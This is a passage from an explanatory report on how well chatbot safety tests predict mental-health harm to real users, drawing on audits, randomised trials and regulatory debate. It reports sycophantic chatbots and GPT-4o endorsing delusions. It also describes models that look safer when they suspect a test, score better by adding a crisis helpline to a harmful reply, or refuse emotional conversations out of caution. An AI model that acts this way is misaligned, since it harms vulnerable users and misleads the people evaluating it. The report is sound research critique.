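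### Do failure rates carry over?

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results for Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, with 20,000 real conversations. It reports that failures were far more common in suicide and self-harm tests than in real use. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Half of the conversations came from September 2025 and half from December. A model read each one four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, and psychologists read all or nearly all of the other 344. They found real signs of risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of these but not in the other three, which all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

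The failure rate depends on the denominator used for those three cases. The table shows several versions of the rate alongside Ash's results on three of the published test sets.

| Measure | Ash's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Test: direct answers to 30 questions about suicide | 11.27% |
| Test: plainly unsafe requests about self-harm and eating disorders | 0.05% |
| Test: jailbreaks about self-harm and suicide | 0.1% |
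| Real use: misses among all 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| Real use: misses among the 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| Real use: misses among flagged conversations with real signs of risk | At least 0.56% |

The last figure leaves out the 264 flagged conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. It is the fairest of the three to compare with a test in which every message concerns self-harm, and it is higher than two of the test results.

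The 11.27% figure is a poor measure of danger. It counts every direct answer, including answers to low-risk questions and to a request for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts, which a good chatbot should answer. Clinicians had rated 11 of the questions as the most dangerous. The researchers asked each of these 100 times, and Ash gave one direct answer in total. On this evidence, whether tests greatly overstate the risk of suicide-related failures depends heavily on which test and denominator one chooses.

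The study also ran its test sets on Ash's language model alone, while real users had the whole product, including the classifier and its crisis banner. Failure in the tests usually meant giving an unsafe or direct answer, but in the audit it meant giving no crisis resources, so a harmful reply with a hotline number would have passed the audit.

All three known misses came from September, but there could be more, because nobody read the conversations that neither the model nor the classifier flagged. The threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists was also higher in December, when the model had to flag it in three of four readings instead of one.

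Even so, the audit found cases that a prepared test would probably not include. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed a later message in that code, but the chatbot still responded with crisis resources. In one of the three misses, the user later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away. The researchers were right to count this as a failure of the safety procedure, but it may not have harmed the user.

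Self-harm scores also fell in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3 Instant and later the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad replies in its online trials of either model.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the trials. OpenAI once estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial of a million replies would include about 500 to such messages. At the failure rates from the simulated conversations, GPT-5.3's predecessor would give about 40 bad replies and GPT-5.3 about 45. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the trial would provide almost no evidence of whether GPT-5.3 was worse. By the same calculation, the August update would increase bad replies from about 17 to about 50, which a trial of this size should detect.

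The August result is therefore better evidence that the test failures did not carry over to real use, provided the unpublished trial was large enough. This may be because the new model failed mainly when users pushed it adversarially, which few real users do.

### Which errors flatter a model?

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Polite, talkative simulated users | Model looks safer |
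| Few turns and no memory | Model probably looks safer, unless the memory includes safety notes |
| A crisis line is enough for a pass | Model looks safer |
| Model suspects a safety test | Model probably looks safer |
| Model takes the conversation for fiction | Model may look worse |
| Adversarial users, or replays chosen for past failures | Model looks worse |
| API version without the product's safeguards | Model looks worse if the safeguards work, as with GPT-4o |
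| Imperfect grader | Model looks safer if failures are common and worse if they are rare |
| Update after the test | Either |

Tests with adversarial personas overestimate how often an ordinary person will get a dangerous reply. Tests that use short conversations without memory can underestimate the risk to people who talk to a chatbot for months, since extra history made GPT-5.4's replies worse in DelusionEval. A test can have both errors, and they do not simply cancel out because they affect different users.

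## What can be learned only by following real people over time?

Some slow effects of chatbot use never appear in a transcript. Max Yousif, an engineer quoted in ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist?*, gives the example of people losing skills because they no longer exercise their own judgement. Researchers have to follow people over time to measure such outcomes, and to learn whether a chatbot caused them, they also have to control who uses which chatbot.

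### Why surveys and chat logs rarely show cause

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and one in eight of the others use a chatbot heavily, 100 of the 200 heavy users will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 800 light users. In a survey, loneliness would be four times as common among heavy users, even though chatbot use had not affected it. Chat logs have the same weakness, because users decide when and how much to write.

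Surveying the same people twice helps show whether the chatbot use or the harm came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, but a divorce or an illness during the year could have led to both. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the missing answers, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

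In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups start out similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment probably caused the difference. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assign. If participants choose how long to chat, any link between chat time and loneliness is still only a correlation.

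### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial is a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Participants talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

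The table shows how each of the four outcomes differed with heavier use, after adjustment for people's earlier scores. "Heavier" means that daily time was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence, such as distress when separated from the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
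| Problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts life | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

All four associations are statistically significant but small. Participants also chose how long they used ChatGPT, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to it more for that reason.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned experimental conditions. The March 2025 version had reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users.

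The earlier result came from an analysis that held daily time constant, which can mislead when the type of chatbot people are assigned affects how long they use it. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people assigned text used it for 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener than most of the text group, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing these two people makes voice seem to protect against loneliness even if it has no effect.

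The versions of ChatGPT did behave differently. Automated graders found empathy in 47% of the text chatbot's messages and 29% of the neutral voice's. They also found that the engaging voice ignored a user's boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. A test that scored only behaviour would have easily distinguished these versions, yet Fang and colleagues found no clear difference between their users after a month.

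That is weak evidence that the differences in behaviour were harmless. People used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed a quick early change. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished and met the rules, which excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running. Randomisation balances the groups at the start of a trial, but that balance can be lost when most participants drop out or are excluded. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not say whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

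### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with far fewer dropouts. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

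The researchers created five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations or subtracted from them. Adding it made the model joke, express emotion and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and cold. In simulations, requests to change style easily overrode a written instruction but barely affected a steered model.

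The table compares people who had a warm version with people who had a cold one.

| Outcome after or during the month | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 points out of 100 |
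| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness and social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Warmth therefore increased attachment without measurably improving or harming health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over the four weeks is unlikely.

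Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A short user trial like the one OpenAI ran in April 2025 would capture the early enthusiasm but not these later changes.

Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their feelings changed over four weeks, and 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show this pattern. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it is a trend in a few ratings and not a diagnosis.

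The trial also tested memory, which most benchmarks leave out. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the difference and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no effect on their emotional or social health. The trial was not designed to test whether memory would matter for someone with a growing delusion.

The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British policy with the model for a month. Those who discussed their lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate trial who talked to the model only once, those who discussed their lives were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were better off. This suggests that talking about their lives didn't help people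 but did them no direct harm. The comparison between trials is less reliable, though, because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

### Two weeks without AI

Neither trial shows what would have happened without a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

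Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly the difference between an average person and someone at the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical work. Some said they had started asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot.

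The effect was larger among people with older accounts, but time spent per day made no difference. That fits poorly with the idea that harm increases with daily use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes more of those routines.

People who gave up AI knew they had done so and may have expected to feel better, which could have affected the results. The one-day group also lost more participants, 26% compared with 14%, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use did not differ significantly between the groups. Either this sample was too small to detect a real difference or people's reports of their use were inaccurate.

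The results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who compared a warm chatbot with a cold one while all participants kept using AI. A chatbot's manner might have little effect on loneliness even if any useful chatbot replaces some human contact. Nobody has tested both effects in one trial.

### Advice, companionship and therapy

The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) states its result. In its longest study, people discussed personal situations with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites the paper as evidence that repeated exposure can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. Zhao and colleagues count it among the studies that found little change in general well-being. Sycophancy may therefore affect people's relationships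 before it affects their general well-being, or three weeks may be too short to tell.

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get it. It also describes experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

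Chatbots can also reduce symptoms. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* summarises a three-week trial that randomly assigned 147 people to a therapy app, ChatGPT or neither. Depression and anxiety fell significantly in both chatbot groups, although most people skipped some sessions.

These findings are compatible with the reports of severe harm. A chatbot could make many people feel slightly better and a few feel much worse, and an average would show only the improvement. If one person in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations, the average would change by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for even Kirk and colleagues to detect.

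### The problem of rare outcomes

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would have 0.69 expected cases in a given week and about a 50% chance of having none.

Finding no cases would say little. The highest rate that would still produce zero cases in 981 people at least 5% of the time is the solution of

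$$(1-p)^{981} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.3%. A trial with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate more than four times OpenAI's estimate.

To detect a difference between two versions of a chatbot, researchers need enough cases in both groups. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates in the two groups. The first *z* is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and the second is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the worse version doubles the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, *n* is about 34,000. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in the group using the better version and 47 in the group using the worse one.

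This calculation assumes two groups of equal size, complete follow-up, perfect detection and one result per person, with nobody's result affecting anyone else's. It also treats OpenAI's one-week figure as the rate for the whole trial. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Only 39% of people finish, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial | 88,000 |
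| The check also wrongly flags 0.1% of people | 66,000 |
| Rate rises by a fifth, to 0.084% | 620,000 |
| The trial lasts four weeks and different people show signs each week, so the rates are 0.28% and 0.56% | 8,400 |

The last row is the most favourable case, which is unrealistic because someone who is manic one week is often still manic the next. The true number for a four-week trial is probably between 8,400 and 34,000 if everything else goes well.

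Money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who completed their trial. At that rate, paying 68,000 participants would cost $6.8 million, not counting staff and interviews to confirm each case.

Researchers could run a cheaper study by measuring something that changes in many people before a few of them become ill, such as hours of sleep or certainty about a belief. About 175 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But researchers would first have to show that the early sign predicts the illness, which requires following enough people who become ill.

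### Whom can researchers ethically enrol?

Recruiting people at high risk would also allow smaller trials. If the expected rates in the two groups were 1% and 2%, each group would need about 2,300 people. But researchers would find it hardest to justify exposing these people to a chatbot that might make them worse.

Fang and colleagues accepted only adults, gave them mental health resources with every survey, and monitored them for extreme use but saw none. Two ethics bodies approved the trials by Kirk and colleagues, who gave participants a button to end any conversation and alert the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults. Of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards.

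These precautions are reasonable, but they limit what the trials can show. Neither trial covers a 16-year-old like Adam Raine. In a well-monitored trial, researchers would also step in when a participant described suicidal plans, and would stop the trial early if serious harm became frequent in one group. They would therefore learn less about what happens to users without that protection.

Other people exclude themselves from studies. Zhao and colleagues could enrol only users who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone too attached to a chatbot to accept was never in the trial. A person having a manic episode is also unlikely to answer surveys on time, and researchers can't tell from the data whether that person was ill or just got bored.

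Researchers can enrol ill people when they expect the treatment to help. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise* (2025) reports on a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated therapy sessions. The 210 participants had significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and prompted them to use it daily for four weeks.

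A similar argument could justify some trials of general chatbots. Researchers could take vulnerable people who already use ChatGPT and randomly give half of them a version designed to be safer, while the others kept the one they had. Nobody would get a more dangerous product than the one they already used. Morrin proposes similar supervised experiments, in which consenting people use chatbots that differ in how sycophantic they are or how they end a worrying conversation. Taking the chatbot away from people who depend on it would be harder to justify, since some users grieve when a companion app closes.

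### Trials take longer than the gap between models

Kirk and colleagues did their fieldwork from April to June 2025 and published in December. Zhao and colleagues ran their trial from May to July 2026 and published in November, by which time OpenAI had replaced the ChatGPT models that their participants had given up. OpenAI put at least four new models or versions into ChatGPT between March and September 2026, so even a four-week trial would take up much of the time between two releases, without counting recruitment or analysis.

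A trial result can remain useful after the tested model is replaced if it concerns a trait that testers can measure in other models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). In the trial, attachment peaked at 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. A developer could score a new model the same way within a day and estimate where it falls on the trial's attachment curve.

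The estimate would be rough because an automated grader scored one reply per prompt, and the curve comes from a single model much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. It also predicts attachment in the general population, not illness in a few people. Still, it links a quick behaviour test to an outcome measured in people, which few system card scores do.

### From a small group of users to everyone

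A developer can learn more from a staged rollout, in which it gives a new version of a model to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else and then widens access. If it picks those users at random, the rollout is a randomised trial. If the first users are volunteers or paying customers, the comparison has the same weakness as a survey, because they may already differ from other users.

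ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a group of 1% of them would include at least 10 million people, enough to study rare events. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a developer comparing two groups of 10 million could detect a relative increase of about 5% in that share, while an academic trial would struggle to detect a doubling.

But the developer sees only what people type. When a user disappears from the logs, the developer can't tell whether they went into hospital or switched to another chatbot. A rollout that lasts a few days can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop, unless the developer keeps some users on the old version for that long. The comparison between versions also depends on which outcomes the developer measures, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic update showed.

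Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial also consented to the study and to the analysis of their conversations, while people in a rollout may not know that they have a different version from other users. This is easy to accept when the versions differ only by a new button, but harder when the company suspects that one of them could worsen someone's delusion.

Usage logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and staff can search them again when a new kind of harm is discovered. But logs alone cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm. If signs of distress rise after an update, the developer needs to compare users who got the update with users who did not, because the news, the school year or a change in who uses the product could also explain the rise.

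Few people outside the companies can see this data. Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave partners data from real use, but only after the company had reviewed every output. Zhao and colleagues instead asked participants to install the researchers' browser extension and share their own records. This method doesn't require a company's permission, but it covers only people who agree to be monitored.

The Human Line Project collects cases after the harm has occurred. It has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Rodrigo, 2026). Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. If that is typical, a trial that recruits only people who want emotional support would miss most of the people at risk. But Brisson acknowledges that the accounts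 come from people who chose to send them in.

Reports of this kind don't include how many people use each chatbot. ChatGPT accounts for most of the cases, which could mean that it is more dangerous or just that more people use it. Under California's companion chatbot law, operators will begin sending the state's Office of Suicide Prevention yearly reports on crisis referrals. These will have a similar limitation, because a rise in referrals could mean that more people are in crisis or that a chatbot is recognising them better. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for a chatbot law in Washington State, told Rodrigo that he would like more transparency from the large developers so that lawmakers could make better-informed decisions.

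Morrin wants doctors to report suspected cases, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to health records with the patients' consent. Researchers could then check for hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. To calculate rates, they would also need to know how many similar people used the same version of the chatbot without becoming ill. Developers could estimate that number, which hospitals don't have, but they lack the medical records.

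## Can harm from prolonged use be tested before release at all?

A developer can test before release whether a model tends to endorse delusions, but not how many people will become deluded after a year of talking to it. Few people in this dispute deny either point. They disagree about how useful a behaviour test is when nobody has measured the effect on people, and about what a developer should have to do until someone has.

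### Five reasons for doubt

The case against testing has five premises. People who accept one do not always accept the others, and most of these people still want better tests.

One premise is that the harm is a change in a person. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, write that existing benchmarks "define what systems should not say", while emotional safety depends on "what effects they should not produce". They add that the person affected may not notice the change. Someone who has gradually stopped caring about friends may not feel this as a loss, so even a survey taken at the time could miss it.

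This means testers can't read an outcome directly from a transcript, but they can still test for behaviour that contributes to it. A food inspector can reject chicken that carries salmonella before anyone falls ill, because earlier research has linked the bacteria to illness. Without that research, the test would be much less informative.

A second premise is that harm takes weeks to develop. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who shows signs of mental health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation, but a worsening illness if it happens over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same. A tester could give a model ten dated sessions and check whether it detects the trend, but most simulators cover only a few sessions and become less realistic over longer periods. The long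 timescale therefore makes behaviour tests harder, but it rules out outcome tests only if the developer won't delay the release. A two-month delay could allow a four-week trial.

The effect of a reply also depends on the user's history. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals shift over months, partly because of events outside the chat, and that users may have symptoms they don't mention. A man who stops taking his medication and never mentions it may look the same in a transcript as one who still takes it. Testers can supply a history, but only one they have on file or can think of. This dependence on history limits how much a behaviour test covers and makes an average outcome a poor forecast for any one person.

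The fourth premise is that severe cases are rare, so a trial might need tens of thousands of people to detect them. This makes it much harder to measure outcomes for users, but hardly affects tests of the model's behaviour, because a tester can simulate as many manic users as the budget allows. The simulation would show how the model responds to mania, but not how many of its users are manic.

Finally, the product changes after release. A speaker who was advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, on AI warned in slides on the agency's website that if it approves individual products, "any approved product will be obsolete upon release". *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, adds that new kinds of failure can always emerge after release because nobody fully understands how the models work. Both points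 count against any permanent certificate of safety. They are a bigger problem for outcome tests than for behaviour tests, because a developer can rerun a behaviour test on every new version, while a trial takes months.

Together, the five premises rule out reliably forecasting how many people a new chatbot will harm, but none of them rules out testing how the chatbot behaves.

### The case for testing behaviour

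The case for testing before release is that some chatbot replies are unacceptable whatever their measured effect, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging a user from seeing family. Similarly, a nurse who told a paranoid patient that his neighbours really were poisoning him would have done something wrong even if he got no worse. Testers can provoke such replies before release, so a developer can be expected to find them and fix the model.

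Like many sceptics, Weilnhammer and colleagues accept that it is "impossible to guarantee in advance how a model will behave in a new situation". They conclude from this that tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable users are indispensable. Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist of Transluce, told Axios that "there are always going to be failures", and she thinks the solution is to anticipate them. *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, calls for stress tests of every new model before the public can use it.

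Researchers at MIT have tried to build such a test from real cases. They simulated more than 2,000 variations of 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had worsened someone's condition, according to Matteo Wong's article *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the researchers' paper, calls current safety testing "fundamentally reactive" and describes their own method as preventative. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Wong more modestly that "what we can do is to simulate some of these cases," and presented the work as a first step until better data and studies of people exist.

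The method can only partly prevent harm, because the researchers simulate cases in which somebody has already been harmed. Varying the user's age or background may reveal related failures, but the tests could still miss a new kind of harm.

The argument from unacceptable behaviour also applies to only a few behaviours. It doesn't cover warmth, praise or constant availability, because these help many people and may harm a few. A developer can aim for zero endorsements of delusions without further research, but it can't choose a sensible target for warmth until it knows how warmth affects people.

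### Does better behaviour mean less harm?

To show that improving a chatbot's test score reduces harm, researchers would need a randomised trial in which the better-scoring version harmed fewer people. They have run such trials for mild effects but apparently not for severe ones.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people read about or discussed interpersonal disputes. Sycophantic AI replies made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured beliefs and intentions, not what people later did.

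*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed people for longer. Its main study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The three chatbots were all GPT-4o with different instructions, and people in those groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Afterwards, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The two groups spent about as much time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ significantly.

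This is probably the best evidence that changing a chatbot behaviour developers already test for affects users' lives. But the difference was 0.19 points, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations, so the study may understate the effect of a product with memory.

Reducing a behaviour does not always reduce its effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest one. A developer that toned down a very warm chatbot could therefore get a better score on a test for excessive warmth while making users more attached.

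Nobody knows how the harm to a deluded user depends on the number of replies that endorse the delusion. In the replay test by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Suppose a deluded user sends 100 messages like the ones in that test, and each reply is independent of the others. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would cut the expected number of endorsements from about 37 to about one, but it would cut the chance of at least one endorsement only from almost 100% to 70% (1 − 0.988^100). The switch would prevent nearly all of the harm if harm is proportional to the number of endorsements, but less than a third if a single endorsement is enough to convince the user.

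Reports from the public can't settle the question either. In the 185 reports collected for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the harm most often began between April and September 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model that August, and in October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better in sensitive conversations. This timing doesn't prove that the changes worked, because people harmed later may not have come forward yet, and news coverage may have prompted earlier victims to do so. The researchers warn that unless reports are collected systematically, a lack of reported cases does not show that a harm isn't occurring.

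How much this gap matters depends on the behaviour. A developer doesn't need proof of benefit to ban a chatbot from endorsing delusions, because the ban removes nothing worthwhile. Making a chatbot colder takes away warmth that some people value, so a developer has more reason to ask for evidence first.

### Test what you can, then keep watching

A third position combines limited tests before release with monitoring afterwards and the power to withdraw the model. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, argues that monitoring after release is "equally necessary" because tests cannot anticipate every harm. It recommends that developers treat psychological safety as a condition of release and that regulators make the monitoring compulsory. It also suggests keeping secure conversation logs that investigators could examine after a serious incident,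 as they do an aircraft's flight recorder.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) gives a small working example, an AI coach for people to use between therapy sessions. Its developers restricted it to reflection and practising skills. They then tested it on a range of clinical situations, had third parties check their red-teaming, and ran a pilot with therapy clients before releasing it more widely. These steps are easier for a coach with a narrow purpose, whose users already have a therapist, than for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything.

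Monitoring can also start too late. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that by the time a crisis detector reacts, the chatbot may already have deepened a user's reliance or displaced other support. A developer that watches only for suicidal messages would miss this earlier harm, just as a test that scores only the last reply misses problems earlier in the conversation. The paper proposes that companies report earlier warning signs to state attorneys general, along with their detectors' false alarms and missed cases.

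### How far does the comparison with medicines go?

Supporters of this approach often compare it with how governments regulate medicines, where imperfect testing can still be worthwhile. Trials of a new drug often miss its rarest side effects, but regulators still require trials and then collect reports from doctors and patients.

| Stage | A new medicine | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Cells and animals | Replays and simulated users |
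| Trials | Before approval, usually against a placebo or existing treatment | Rare, and mostly after release |
| Decision to release | An independent regulator | The developer |
| Surveillance | Reports to a public body, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme | Mainly the developer's own monitoring, plus cases that volunteers collect |

Some people want to apply this system to chatbots that offer psychotherapy. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, asked the FDA to require at least two randomised trials of each such chatbot, according to its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* explains that these trials need a control group because depression and stress come and go without treatment, so people may improve while using a chatbot that does nothing for them.

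The FDA's advisers found it hard to say what evidence would be enough. The 11 committee members sat in silence when FDA staff asked them about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," one doctor said, according to Law360. By early February 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot.

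The comparison with drugs is weaker for general chatbots, partly because a company can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a pill approved this year will contain the same drug next year. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA speakers described one possible answer, in which a developer would submit a plan for monitoring the product's performance and a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance how the product may change.

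The speaker whose slides predicted instant obsolescence proposed that the FDA review the company instead of each product. Such a review might have revealed in early 2025 that OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. But a company with a good process can still release a bad model, so company reviews would work better alongside product tests than in place of them.

A chatbot has no fixed dose either. Kirk and colleagues used "dose" to mean how strongly their chatbot sought a relationship, but it could also mean hours or messages, which users choose for themselves. Participants in their trial talked for five to ten minutes each weekday. Wong mentions a lawsuit in which ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours, about one every two minutes. A trial of such short sessions would not tell researchers much about use that heavy.

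Medicines and medical devices also have an intended use. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* quotes experts who think this concept doesn't work well for AI tools because they can do too many tasks. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) adds that people use chatbots for mental health however they are labeled, and that many developers call their chatbots "companionship" or wellness products to avoid regulation as medical devices. As a result, general chatbots often have no health regulator, even when people use them in ways that closely resemble clinical care, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*.

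Classifying chatbots as medical devices would not guarantee a clinical trial. Tech Policy Press cites a study of about 1,000 FDA-cleared AI medical devices, which found that public companies had not clinically tested most of the devices they later recalled.

Withdrawing a chatbot also differs from withdrawing a drug. Doctors can often move patients from a recalled drug to a similar one. But when Replika changed its companion chatbots, users saw the altered version as a different being and mourned the old one, according to research that Ifländer and colleagues cite. A developer that may have to withdraw a chatbot therefore needs a plan for the people attached to it.

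### Will developers train their models to pass?

Once a test is public, developers can tune a model to pass it, on purpose or by accident. Weilnhammer and colleagues make this criticism of fixed sets of questions, but it applies to published personas too.

Training a model on a test is legitimate if the model learns from the published conversations to stop endorsing delusions in general. But it may learn only to recognise those conversations, or to score better by adding a crisis helpline number to an otherwise harmful reply.

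Private personas would let an outside tester tell these cases apart. A model that scores 98% on the published personas and 96% on the private ones has probably learned something general. If its private score is only 80%, it has probably learned to handle just the published personas, provided the two sets are equally difficult. Outsiders can't check whether a private test is fair, but the tester could reduce this problem by publishing each private set after using it and writing a new one.

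Replacing behaviour tests with user ratings would not avoid the problem, as OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 showed.

### Will stricter scoring drive people away?

Another objection is that developers who fear a bad score will make their chatbots refuse emotional conversations, depriving people who benefit from them. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) studied online discussions in which many users described relief from isolation and mental overload. Some of these users could not afford or reach professional help. Reason (2025), arguing against FDA regulation, cites a ten-week study by the developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, in which 72% of users reported feeling less lonely.

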